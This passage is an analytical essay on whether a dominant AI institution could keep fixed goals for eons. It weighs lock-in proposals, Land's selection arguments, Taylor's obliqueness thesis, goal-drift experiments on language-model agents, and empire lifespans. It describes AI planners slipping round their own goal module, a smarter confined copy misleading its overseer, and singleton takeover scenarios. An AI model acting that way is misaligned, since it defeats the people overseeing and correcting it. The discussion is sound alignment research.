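They doubt that it would need so much. The institution would have to keep others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. It could probably tolerate dissent, because a ruler who does not depend on human soldiers and officials has less to fear from their opinions. It might have to ban any AI more capable than its own, because its own AI might not understand what the better one was doing. They are least sure about computer security, because a single successful hack in a centralised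 world might cause damage everywhere.

These precautions would not stop an alien civilisation, which might be stronger than the institution when they first met. The authors think this meeting is probably billions of years away. In one or two billion years, the ageing Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life, so an institution that lasted longer would have to settle other solar systems. Eventually it would run out of usable energy. Leaving aside aliens, the authors think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

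### Learning and reflection

Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about storage and disruption solid. They are less certain that the agents would stay faithful, because they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift.

Error correction compares a copy with an original, so it can't settle a case that the original doesn't cover. Suppose the founders wanted to preserve democracy, and centuries later an uploaded voter makes a million copies of herself just before an election. A stored founder could rule on whether each copy gets a vote, but that ruling would be a new decision. Another copy of the same founder might hear the facts in a different order and decide the opposite, even though both founders had kept the original goal intact.

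The paper suggests several ways to detect drift in such cases. An AI has probably drifted if its new judgments contradict something the original stated plainly. The institution can also give a less-informed copy of the AI a fair summary of the new reasoning and ask whether that reasoning breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken. Another warning sign is a judgment that depends on the order in which the AI heard the arguments. A short summary can make a good decision sound terrible, so the less-informed copy should object only when it is very sure. But if the AI's values change gradually, the copy might never have grounds to be that sure.

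In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, the computer scientist Wei Dai imagined a civilisation committed to hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. One of its AIs finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design of "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, would be twice as efficient. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that is widespread among the civilisation's AIs, and the new material is actually optimised for something else. AIs with this flaw would approve the design even though every stored copy of the goal was intact. The civilisation could instead commit itself to the exact original design, but that design might be poor, and a bad argument could still mislead it about how to make more of it.

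Finnveden broadly agreed. A civilisation that wanted to go on thinking about its values could repeat the reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AIs review it. He guessed that competent civilisations would usually reach correct answers where correct answers exist, provided they stayed open-minded. A civilisation afraid to take that chance could be "unreasonably conservative" and give most AIs narrow jobs, let a few work on engineering and allow none to do anything resembling philosophy, though he said this seemed like a bad idea.

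The paper describes even stricter versions. The institution could use weak AIs to recognise dangerous arguments and keep them away from everyone else, and if it had enough power it could ban such inquiry worldwide. At the extreme, it could halt technological and social change altogether, so that nobody would ever have to interpret the goal in a new situation. The authors are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because a society that gave up growth and new technology could avoid most occasions for drift.

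Wei Dai objected that how much value lock-in would sacrifice is more informative than whether it is feasible. If the only workable method gave up 99 per cent of the universe's potential value, that loss would be the important fact about it. He acknowledged that this objection might be unfair, since he already thought lock-in feasible for anyone willing to make extreme sacrifices. He also doubted that an institution could stop philosophy while continuing to develop technology, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. An institution that stopped developing technology too early might still be on Earth when the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

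Halting progress to preserve its goals would set the institution back even more if it had a rival, because it would fall behind at the rival's full growth rate. Halting progress is therefore a remedy only for an institution that already dominates everyone it could meet.

An accelerationist could argue that this concedes a point: if an institution can be sure of its goals only by refusing to think, then goals are less independent of intelligence than the orthogonality thesis suggests, and any mind that keeps learning will outgrow its original goals. Finnveden and colleagues accept that something like this is possible. If some form of moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts whatever anyone believes, then institutions that pursued philosophy seriously might end up behaving alike despite starting from very different goals. The full variety of goals could then persist only among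 institutions that refused some kinds of inquiry. But agreement on moral facts would support Land only if those facts favoured intelligence or growth above everything else, which needs a separate argument.

Some changes of mind are also welcome. The authors suggest an institution that resists every change except those from sources it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This is more attractive than a frozen society, but the institution would have to tell good reflection from bad, and Wei Dai's example casts doubt on that ability.

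### When several institutions last

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* summarises *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher William MacAskill. He describes an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution. Its owners store copies in several places and periodically reload the original to check on AIs that have since learned new things. He compares this to replacing the Supreme Court with the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, whose views on the American constitution would be final.

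This is close to the design in *AGI and Lock-in*, but MacAskill adds ways for values to persist without a world institution. Death has always removed rulers, and each new generation has held somewhat different values from the last. Digital minds need not age, and medicine might greatly extend human lives. Most new beings will probably be AIs whose makers can choose their preferences, and parents might do the same for their children. People might also learn to alter their own minds, so a zealot could make himself permanently certain of his religion. Once a civilisation has invented all the major technologies, new inventions will no longer upset its balance of power. MacAskill is not very confident that these things will happen, but he thinks there is more than a one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress, will start within ten years.

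A reader of Forethought's summary asked whether natural selection would resume if several of these lasting institutions had conflicting values. Immortality, designed offspring and self-modification do nothing to prevent that. They allow goals to be inherited more exactly, which helps the faster-growing institution because it never loses the goal that makes it grow.

MacAskill's answer to the problem of rivals is defence-dominance, meaning that holding a territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. If star systems are strongly defence-dominant, their first owners could in principle keep them indefinitely, apart from any they sell or give away. That would protect an institution's holdings after settlement ended, but their extent would still depend on how fast it had expanded.

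## A paperclip maximiser that must pay to keep its goal

Error correction can preserve a goal, but copying, checking and policing all use resources. Nick Land and his followers think that a mind that uses resources to keep an arbitrary goal will therefore lose to one that wants only to become more intelligent, and that even a ruler without rivals can never stop using resources this way. The paperclip maximiser is a good test of this claim because wanting paperclips doesn't help an agent grow.

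### Land's case against fixed goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed drives that nearly any advanced AI would have, such as self-preservation, efficiency and the acquisition of resources. Most writers treat these as instrumental goals, since they help with almost any final goal. In posts on his blog, Land argued that they are the only real final goals. He thought that every final goal in nature began as a means and was then exaggerated. Sex, for example, spreads genes, but animals came to want it for its own sake. Land considered intelligence the greatest of these means because it improves all the others. He concluded that an AI that works on its own intelligence will outcompete any AI held back by a goal imposed from outside.

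Land also reworked a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the usual version, somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows the pill would lead him to kill. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he could understand only after taking it. Land called the desire to take it the "will-to-think". He argued that anyone who refuses is trusting something more than intelligence, and that only those who accept can think their own position through without undermining it.

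This last argument is weak. A paperclip maximiser could think about the pill at length and still refuse it, because the mind that woke up afterwards might not make paperclips. It would be reasoning well, in service of a goal that Land doesn't respect. Land also asked which side would win, which is a better question.

He took the absence of large brains for most of the history of life as some evidence that it is very hard to keep a powerful mind working to spread its genes. But brains use a lot of energy, and a clever animal that can't learn from others has to discover nearly everything for itself. Large brains may have been rare simply because their benefits seldom outweighed the energy they used.

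In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace turned Land's position into a more definite argument about the burdens of keeping a goal. He argues that selection rewards intelligence more generally than a claw or a shell, because intelligence helps an animal adapt to any way of life, while a claw or a shell suits only one. To keep its goal, he says, a paperclip maximiser would have to preserve the concept of a paperclip while its understanding of the world changed, and go on wanting paperclips after learning that the desire was an accident of training. It would also have to resist changes that made its motives more adaptive, and defend its territory against competitors who pursued power more directly. The essay doesn't estimate how large any of these burdens would be.

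### What each part of the job costs

In a race, only the difference between the resources two agents give up affects their relative size, and the effect depends on whether the amount given up stays fixed or grows with the agent. Suppose two agents grow at the same rate on whatever resources they have free, and one locks away 1 per cent of its starting resources to protect its goal. If it never has to add to that store, it ends up at about 99 per cent of the other's size, however long the race lasts. If it has to lock away 1 per cent of everything it acquires, its relative size halves every hundred doublings.

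The storage needed for the goal barely grows with the size of the civilisation. Even a petabyte record, kept in the 25 copies required in Finnveden's calculation, would take up no more room in a civilisation of a million planets than in a civilisation of one. Distant colonies would need their own copies, but these would add almost no burden even to a space probe. Other agents also have to store information, since a pure expander has to copy the instructions for making more of itself, and an agent devoted to intelligence needs some record of what counts as intelligence.

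Translation is harder, because an agent whose physics contains only quantum fields has to work out which arrangements of those fields are paperclips. Lumpenspace compares this work to a tax that people can ignore when they order stationery, but that could matter in a contest for the whole reachable universe, where a power-seeker could optimise directly over whatever its physics contains, without translating.

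A paperclip maximiser probably needs few resources to keep its goal. It has to translate the goal into new terms only when its basic picture of the world changes, and it can then copy the translation everywhere. It can also put off this work while it gathers resources, because it doesn't need to know exactly what a paperclip is until it starts making them. Physicists could still recognise paperclips after the discovery of quantum mechanics, because the new theory had to agree with the old one about the behaviour of wire.

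For other goals, the larger danger is a wrong translation. The original goal may not settle a new case, such as whether every copy of an uploaded voter gets a vote. Some goals may also contain contradictions that become apparent only when an agent tries to carry them out. An agent can devote many resources to such a problem and still end up with a different goal.

Competition helps pure expanders keep their goal, an advantage lumpenspace could have emphasised more. If some of their descendants misunderstand what counts as growth, those descendants grow more slowly and the others replace them. This corrects the mistake without any effort on the expanders' part, but competition would not correct a paperclip maximiser's mistake about paperclips. An agent that values intelligence for its own sake also lacks this advantage. There are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent, including different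 branches of mathematics, and the ones the agent cares about may not be the ones that help it spread.

Refusing upgrades could be a much greater disadvantage. Suppose that each upgrade doubles an agent's ability and takes a year to develop. One agent installs every upgrade immediately. Its rival first spends a month checking that the upgrade won't change its goal, and can't start developing the next one until the check is finished. The careful agent completes 12 upgrades in the time the other completes 13, so its relative ability halves every 13 years. If it can develop the next upgrade during the check, it stays only one month behind and keeps about 94 per cent of the other's ability.

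This assumes that the upgrade passes. If the most capable designs can't be combined with a desire for paperclips, the maximiser has to do without them, and its disadvantage grows with every design it turns down. Resets and majority votes would catch some harmful changes, but they wouldn't make these designs safe. Nobody knows how many such designs there are. Land's pill is frightening because Gandhi can find out what it does only by swallowing it. An AI could give the pill to a confined copy and watch what happened, although a copy that had become much more intelligent might be able to mislead it.

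The intelligence-seeker also has to turn down some upgrades. One might make it better at seizing resources but less interested in thinking, and it would then no longer be the kind of mind Land admired. An agent that protects no goal avoids the work of checking changes, but it will also accept ones that leave it lazy, confused or easy to rob.

The last burden is watching for threats. Much of this work falls on every agent, because anyone who owns something has to defend it. Guarding the border also gets easier relative to size. When a spherical territory doubles in radius, its volume grows eightfold and its surface only fourfold, so each unit of territory has half as much border to guard. But a paperclip maximiser must also make sure that its descendants still want paperclips, and the number of descendants grows with the territory. A pure expander needs less of this monitoring, because it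 doesn't mind what its descendants want as long as they keep growing. Even so, if its colonies rob one another, they will grow more slowly than colonies that cooperate.

### What a cost does without a rival

Lumpenspace writes that an agent burdened with translation "may lose to power-seekers" in a ruthless Darwinian race. That is true if the agent has rivals, but a maximiser that already controlled the whole galaxy would have none, so spending resources on guarding its goal would only mean making fewer paperclips.

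The maximiser would be spending those resources well by its own standards, because a successor with some other goal would make hardly any paperclips. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of keeping its goal without guards and a 99 per cent chance with them. If it spends a fraction *k* of its resources on guards, it should expect to make 0.99 × (1 − *k*) of the maximum number of paperclips, compared with 0.5 if it spends nothing. It therefore does better with guards as long as they take less than about 49 per cent of its resources.

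A goal that is a burden to keep dies out only when something else avoids the burden and grows by displacing the goal. That something could be part of the singleton, such as a province, a colony or even a part of the ruler's own mind. One sympathiser with Land's view imagined an AI in which a simple module scores possible futures by how many paperclips they contain, while other modules do the planning. The planners grow more intelligent but the scoring module does not. Eventually the planners develop their own drives and find ways around the scoring module, much as people use contraception even though their sex drive evolved for reproduction. The AI then stops making paperclips, even though it has no rival anywhere in the universe.

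This is a real way for a singleton to lose its goal, and it is a better argument for Land's side than the translation tax. But it depends on how the mind is built, because it can happen only if the planners vary, keep whatever influence they gain, and cannot be stopped. A designer, or an AI that understood its own workings, might be able to watch the planners and step in, which genes could not do with human brains. Developers do not yet know how to do this reliably, so the danger is greatest for a singleton that begins with a mind nobody understands.

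### Can a singleton stop getting smarter?

Lumpenspace calls lock-in the strongest objection to his view. An AI with a stupid goal might need only one decisive victory over wiser minds, after which it could keep everyone else too weak to compete.

He answers that a ruler of the universe would still need intelligence to repair itself, manage its star systems, keep its descendants in line and prepare for dangers it can't fully imagine. In the discussion of his essay, he went further and argued that a ruler that stops becoming more intelligent will stagnate and break up, as he thinks past empires did, and that selection will then resume among the pieces.

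A paperclip maximiser would still need intelligence to survive after its victory, but that doesn't mean it would need ever more of it. A race between rivals has no natural stopping point because a rival becomes more cunning when someone learns to predict it, while stars and asteroids do not. If an agent faces only nature, there may be some level of ability at which it can handle every danger it is likely to meet, and any ability beyond that would be of no use to a mind that wanted paperclips.

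Descendants are more like rivals, because they can improve. A singleton can limit how intelligent they become, but it then loses the work that better minds could have done. It also has to decide how much intelligence is enough without knowing every danger in advance, so it should keep a large margin. Even that margin may be too small if it later meets an alien civilisation that never stopped improving. These are good reasons to expect a singleton to be very intelligent and to keep learning for a long time, but they don't show that it must either improve forever or collapse.

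If the maximiser lasted for a billion years before collapsing, it could turn a great many star systems into paperclips, and they would still be paperclips for whoever came afterwards. Lumpenspace accepts something close to this. He says that if a singleton locked in a narrow goal before selection could act, his view would be "much less comforting", even if it were true in the long run.

He also doubts that such a victor is likely. One reader replied that becoming a singleton might not be so hard. Like Bostrom, this reader noted that the largest powers have grown over time, and added that a stable world order might already exist before anyone settled space. That order would then expand into surroundings that vary little from star to star, so it would meet fewer surprises than lumpenspace expects.

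### When a means becomes an end

A paperclip maximiser that must be highly intelligent to survive can still value intelligence only as a means of making paperclips. The difference between it and an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake would show when intelligence stopped being useful. Near the end of the universe, with no threats left and energy running out, the maximiser would turn its last computers into paperclips, while the other agent would keep them running. Before then, the two might behave identically for billions of years, which is how an agent with an unusual goal could avoid falling behind its competitors.

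Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the reverse example, in which an alien credibly offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of paperclips, even though they don't value paperclips for their own sake. In the same way, a paperclip maximiser can be good at science because science helps it make paperclips.

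Lumpenspace accepts that such an agent could study physics and gather computing power "for now". But he thinks selection depends both on whether an agent can pursue a useful means on one occasion and on whether its motives survive long reflection and great changes in its understanding. His evidence comes from people. Our ancestors' urge to explore the next valley became a wish to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and their desire for status helped produce rockets, chess and abstract mathematics.

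These examples show means turning into ends, but they also show how varied the ends can be. People have used their intelligence to build particle accelerators and monasteries, to care for animals and to prevent births that their genes would have favoured. Lumpenspace mentions several of these uses himself. If intelligence frees a mind from the goals that produced it, the mind may develop a wide range of new goals instead of a single desire for more intelligence.

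Evolution also made means into ends for a special reason. Mice can't understand genes or plan how to spread them, so they evolved hunger and fear instead. A mind that can reason about the distant future doesn't need hunger, because it can work out that it will starve unless it looks for food. Today's AI developers are in a position closer to evolution's, since they reward behaviour without choosing exactly which motives will produce it. Training might therefore give an AI a love of exploration or power that its developers never intended. This is a serious point about how a powerful AI would get its first goals, but it does not show that the AI would later replace them.

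Lumpenspace thinks it is contradictory to imagine a mind that can conquer the world but never notices that its goal is a leftover from training. He calls this "Godlike means, buglike ends". A critic in the discussion replied that the AI would notice and not care. People know that evolution gave them their love for their children, and they still love their children. Lumpenspace has arguments about efficiency and competition, but he gives no separate reason why learning where a goal came from should make an agent give it up.

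### Possible minds and likely winners

Some critics said that lumpenspace was attacking a claim nobody had made, but Arbital states a strong form of the orthogonality thesis as well as the basic one. The strong form says that making an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than the goal itself makes it. If a goal requires solving an impossible equation, intelligence will not help, but a brilliant mind should be able to have an ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, as easily as a dull one.

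The critics argued that both forms concern what someone with a deep understanding of minds could build, and do not predict which minds would emerge from a messy process of training and competition. One critic thought it trivially true that competition favours some goals over others.

Lumpenspace and his supporters replied that people often use the thesis to support predictions. For example, when someone suggests that a superintelligent AI would develop rich and complicated goals, someone else answers "orthogonality" as though that settled the matter. The complaint is partly right, because anybody who expects a paperclip maximiser needs a further argument about how developers will train AI and who will win the race. But the same distinction limits lumpenspace's conclusion, because an argument about which goals competition favours cannot show that a goal would fail once competition had ended.

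Another objection is that, even if competition continues, it may not favour intelligence. Thinking and storing a detailed picture of the world both use energy, so selection should remove any intelligence that does not bring in at least as much energy as it uses. Through much of history, greater intelligence has opened up new supplies of energy, which may explain why it seems to be increasing. If those supplies are finite, further thinking may eventually find no new ones. The winners would then be pure expanders, the simplest machines that could still spread and consume what was left, and most of them might not be very intelligent.

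A reader of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* made a similar point about ants, which are very successful without being clever. The reader suggested that small artificial agents might do even better, since they could copy themselves using very few resources and adopt useful tricks from competitors. They might defeat a few brilliant minds by being numerous, fast and varied. Lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the universe, and that if they were, people could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt.

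Others added that intelligence makes up for the resources it uses. Humans, the species that thinks the most, have taken control of most of the Earth's resources, and a swarm of simple probes with a bad military strategy might lose to a smaller force that planned well. The most successful groups would probably combine many kinds of mind, with a few highly intelligent ones directing many simple machines.

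This is a reasonable answer to the idea that competition will always favour stupidity, but it doesn't show that intelligence can survive as a final goal. A group that keeps a few great minds because they help it win is using intelligence as a means, and has a reason to get rid of them if they stop helping. Lumpenspace himself argued that an intelligent agent should be able to think deeply when it needs to, without doing so all the time. But an agent that thinks only when thinking is useful doesn't value thinking for its own sake. An agent that does will sometimes go on thinking when it could be expanding, and will then give up some growth to keep its goal, just as a paperclip maximiser does. If selection is as ruthless as Land believed, it threatens intelligence, the goal he favoured, along with everyone else's goals.

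### When goals and beliefs do not come apart

The arguments so far have treated an agent's goal as separate from its knowledge, so that the agent could learn without its goal changing. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that minds work this way. She rejects the strong form of orthogonality, the view that intelligence and goals are basically independent. She also rejects the opposite view, which she constructs from Land's remarks and calls diagonality, that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Her own obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without bringing all agents to the same ones, because minds do not divide neatly into beliefs that change with learning and goals that don't.

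One of Taylor's arguments is that an agent's goals change as it learns, because they are expressed in concepts that belong to its picture of the world. An agent that wants to help people, for example, needs some idea of what a person is, and that idea changes as its picture of the world does. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating an old goal into a new picture, so a faithful translation may not exist, however many resources the agent spends on it.

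Another argument is mathematical. In standard decision theory, an agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value,

∑ P(*w*) × U(*a*, *w*)

where P(*w*) is the probability that it gives to each possible state of the world *w*, and U(*a*, *w*) is how much it values the result of the action in that state. Imagine one agent who thinks that rain and sunshine are equally likely and cares equally about what happens in either case. A second agent thinks that rain is twice as likely as sunshine, but cares half as much about what happens when it rains. For the second agent, the higher probability and the lower value cancel out, so the two will always choose the same action. Nobody could tell from these choices whether the agents differed in their beliefs, in their goals or in neither.

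Taylor regards this as one of her weaker arguments. One objection is that an engineer who builds a mind with a separate file for its goal doesn't have to guess the goal from the mind's behaviour. The result shows that the division between goals and beliefs can be arbitrary from the outside, but it doesn't rule out building a mind with a clear division inside.

Taylor has a more technical reason to think that building one would be difficult. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which a growing number of computer programs trade on whether each statement is true. Different markets can converge on different probabilities for statements that can never be proved or disproved, while each market keeps adjusting its probabilities to fit better with its other results. She suspects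 that an advanced mind's goals would behave similarly. Thinking would keep changing them, but two minds might never agree even if they thought forever.

If she is right, a singleton could lose its original goal just by learning, even with no rivals, rebellious parts or copying errors. This is a more serious problem for a permanent ruler than the resources needed for storage or surveillance, and it explains why the most cautious designs for a lasting institution restrict philosophy. But this drift is not selection, and it need not lead towards intelligence or growth. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* cites Taylor in support and adds that the drift has a direction. That claim depends on competition, so it is weakest for a singleton.

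Taylor also thinks the truth is much closer to Land's view than to strong orthogonality. She roughly guesses that intelligence and goals are only about three degrees from complete convergence, though she admits it is unclear what this number measures. She compares anyone who wants to influence the distant future to someone steering a boat in a current. Ignoring the current is useless, but a sailor who accounts for it still has some choice about where to land.

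### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have begun to test how well current AI systems keep a goal, though on a far smaller scale. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in a controlled environment where actions that served one objective could not serve another, so each choice showed which objective the agent was following. The report defines goal drift as a tendency to depart from a neutral baseline, either because the environment offers a competing goal or because the agent has been pursuing another goal as a means. The second case is a small version of Land's claim that means become ends.

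The researchers followed the agents over more than 100,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process), roughly the length of a novel. During a run, a record of earlier actions built up in the text the agent worked from, and users could press it to do something else. All the agents tended to drift from their goals more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when the researchers applied adversarial pressure.

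*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up, concludes that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals. It also cites Vending-Bench, a simulation by Backlund and Petersson (2025) in which an agent manages a vending-machine business. Even capable models can fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens. But an agent that ruins its business may have lost track of its stock, so such a failure doesn't necessarily mean that its goals have changed.

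The same doubt applies to the goal-drift experiments. Arike and colleagues studied drift in a finished model while it was running. The model's trained weights stayed the same and only the text it was given changed, so an operator could remove that text by starting again with the original instructions. A paperclip maximiser in Land's scenario would be redesigning the mind that holds the goal, so it might have no unchanged version to go back to. It is also uncertain whether an instruction given to a language model is a final goal. It may be more like a manager's instructions, which an employee can gradually forget without changing what he wants from life.

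The results are evidence against the assumption that an AI will keep whatever objective it receives. They give little support to the idea that AIs drift towards intelligence in particular, because the experimenters chose the competing objectives. Lumpenspace says one thing that would change his mind is evidence of self-modifying systems that protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general expansion of their options. To test for this, researchers would have to let an agent rewrite itself many times and offer it upgrades that raised its ability but threatened its goal. To test his claim about selection, they would also need a competitor that accepted every upgrade, and enough time to see whether it pulled ahead.

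## Past empires and closed countries

Lumpenspace uses history to support his claim that a stagnant ruler breaks up. In the discussion of his essay, he complained that the word "singleton" suggests an eternal, unchanging agent, and proposed a weaker notion, the "Lonelyton", a world order with one agency at the top that can effectively control its own domain. He thinks there have been many of these, each supreme in a smaller world, including Rome, the Mongol khanate, the Aztec Empire, the Mesopotamian city of Uruk, Calvin's Geneva, the British Empire and the Atlantic order that followed the Cold War. He says none of them escaped selection. The British Empire was intensely inventive and helped produce the Industrial Revolution, but it then stagnated and dissolved, and its parts kept competing.

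His definition makes this conclusion easier to reach. A Lonelyton only has to control its domain, while Bostrom's singleton must also be able to stop outside threats. The Aztec Empire therefore qualifies as a Lonelyton, even though, as Finnveden and colleagues note, Spanish invaders and their native allies conquered it after about a century. France annexed Geneva in 1798. The British Empire at its height held about a quarter of the world's land and people, but it had powerful rivals throughout. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, Taagepera measured the concentration of political power over 5,000 years using an "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight. This number fell from close to a million to 24 when measured by area, and from about a thousand to 15 when measured by population. If the trend continued, the effective number would reach one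 around the year 4000.

A power surrounded by rivals is poor evidence about a power that has none. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, which is not on lumpenspace's list, is a better test because it faced little foreign competition for two centuries.

### Tokugawa Japan

Tokugawa Ieyasu won a civil war in 1600 and in 1603 became shogun, the military ruler who governed in the emperor's name. His family held the office until 1867. They aimed to stay in power and to prevent a return to the wars between regional lords, which had lasted more than a century.

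In the 1630s Ieyasu's grandson Iemitsu forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese, whose missionaries he saw as a threat. Dutch merchants could stay, but only on a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. Trade with China, Korea and the Ryukyu Islands continued under supervision. The roughly 260 lords kept their own lands, taxes and soldiers, but they had to spend every other year in Edo, now Tokyo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages when they went home. Keeping up two households also used money they might have spent on rebellion.

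The system achieved its aims for a very long time. After the regime crushed a rising of mostly Christian peasants in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries. Japanese firearms improved little in that time, while European ones improved a great deal. But farmers kept guns to scare animals off their crops and lords kept armouries, so Finnveden and colleagues go too far when they say that the isolated country almost completely suppressed the use of guns.

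Japanese society still changed. The population grew quickly, then levelled off at around 30 million. Merchants, officially the lowest of the main social classes, became rich by lending to lords and samurai. The samurai lived on fixed payments of rice, and many turned from warriors into indebted clerks. In 1720 the government relaxed its ban on foreign books, and scholars began to learn Western medicine and gunnery from Dutch texts. Others wrote about the emperor's ancient authority, which later gave the regime's enemies another ruler to be loyal to.

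Even Japan's policy of isolation changed from a means into something like an end, as lumpenspace would expect. Iemitsu had imposed his restrictions for practical reasons, to keep out missionaries and prevent lords from growing rich on foreign trade. When a Russian envoy asked for trade in 1804, the government refused on the ground that ancestral law forbade it. But this new end made the country weaker, and for another half-century no competitor punished Japan for it.

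In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with four American warships. He returned the next year with a larger squadron and obtained a treaty opening two ports. If Japan's military ability had equalled America's or Europe's when the Portuguese left in 1639, and had then grown one percentage point a year more slowly, it would have been less than an eighth of theirs by the time Perry arrived. Until the ships came, this gap had not affected who ruled Japan.

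The last shogun gave up his office only 14 years after Perry's arrival. He was brought down by the lords of Satsuma and Choshu rather than by a foreign army. Their ancestors had fought on the losing side in 1600, but the shogunate had left them with land and soldiers, and that decision determined who would replace it. The lords bought Western weapons, allied with each other and defeated the shogun's supporters in the emperor's name. The government's debts and peasant discontent had been growing well before 1853, so the regime might eventually have fallen without Perry. But these pressures had not produced a successful challenge in two and a half centuries, which suggests that foreign powers largely determined when it fell.

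The events that followed are good evidence for the accelerationists. The new government adopted the slogan "rich country, strong army", and within a few decades Japan had railways, a conscript army and colonies. A regime devoted to growth had replaced one devoted to stability because Japan's neighbours had grown faster. But this selection took place in a multipolar world, which Japan had rejoined when it could no longer keep foreign fleets away.

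### How long states last

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, examined 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. They lasted about 220 years on average, and their lifespans fitted an exponential distribution, in which the chance of collapse in any year does not depend on the empire's age. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found the same pattern in 168 empires, with a mean of 298 years and a median of 210. An empire with a yearly risk of collapse of 1 in 298 has about a 3.5 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. For a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years, an AI institution would need a yearly risk more than 300,000 times lower.

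In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found instead that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off. Their main database covers 324 states between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE. A second database of 291 polities gave similar results, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

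Neither a rising risk nor a constant one shows by itself whether a state fell to internal decay or to outside enemies. Ciliberti leans towards reading a constant risk as a sign of outside enemies, since an empire competes with neighbours that keep adapting, so its age does not make it safer. But a constant risk can also come from inside. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate for over two thousand years, with a half-life of ten years, and illness and palace plots ended many of those reigns. A rising risk might equally come from outside, if neighbours had gradually learned a successful state's methods of war.

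Scheffer told Wageningen University's magazine Resource that the statistics do not show why states ended, though he suspects that older ones were less resilient (*Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan*, 2023). His co-author Tim Kohler, an archaeologist, argues that droughts and other catastrophes are often "just triggers" whose effect depends on a society's internal condition (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023).

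The studies also differ in what they count as the end of a state. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the database behind Scheffer's main result. The database counts complete collapses as endings, but also coups and changes of political form, such as Rome's move from republic to empire. Ciliberti's database treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one state but counts each Chinese dynasty separately.

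None of these databases records how long a state kept its goals. A state can lose its values long before it falls, or pass them on to the states that replace it. The Roman state survived after Christian emperors banned sacrifices to its official gods in the fourth century. In China, many dynasties fell, but their successors kept choosing officials by examination for most of the 1,300 years before 1905.

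### Which causes would remain

Finnveden and colleagues group the past causes of instability under foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological and social change, and internal rebellion. They argue that none of these would necessarily bring down a dominant AI institution.

Foreign countries can undermine a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A worldwide singleton would have no such neighbours and would not face the kind of foreign pressure that opened Japan, unless it met aliens or lost control of its own colonies.

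Ageing would matter less too, since an AI needs no heir. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But other dangers usually end a dictator's rule before ageing does, so an ageless ruler would still need protection from those around it. Finnveden and colleagues also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years if nobody aged. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 Roman emperors died violently, by murder, suicide or in battle.

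New technology can change which values prosper. Farming let large groups live close together, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that any invention would help a powerless faction enough to overthrow a ruler with an unlimited supply of loyal AIs. The British Empire, by contrast, could not stop Germany and the United States from using industrial methods that Britain had pioneered, and both overtook it in industry. A singleton could restrict who used its inventions, but its distant provinces would need many of those inventions to do their work.

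The remaining cause is rebellion. Some revolts succeed because soldiers or officials join them or stand aside, and others succeed despite resistance from the state's supporters. Enough loyal AIs would prevent both, which is a strong answer to the Roman and Japanese examples. But AIs built to one design might all revolt together, which Roman legions seldom did, partly because each had its own commander and interests.

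### Decay without invaders

A defender of the singleton can say that history contains no examples of one, because every past empire had outside rivals, mortal rulers and ambitious soldiers. Accelerationists reply that internal decay would recur at any scale. The best quantitative support for this comes from *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, which describes a computer model of agrarian states in the Old World. About 30 per cent of the simulated states collapse from within, and growing neighbours annex the rest. Larger states have fewer neighbours able to invade them, so a greater proportion collapse from within. All the largest simulated empires end this way, and they do not last longer in proportion to their size.

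In the model, a state collapses when its elite outgrows the positions available to it. The earliest states take around 500 years to reach this point, and later ones take about 200 because they start with larger populations. This plausibly explains why an empire might fall without an invader, but the model assumes the mechanism acts on every agrarian state, so it cannot show that decay is independent of scale. The mechanism also depends on families whose children expect good positions, whereas an AI institution could create exactly as many officials as it needed.

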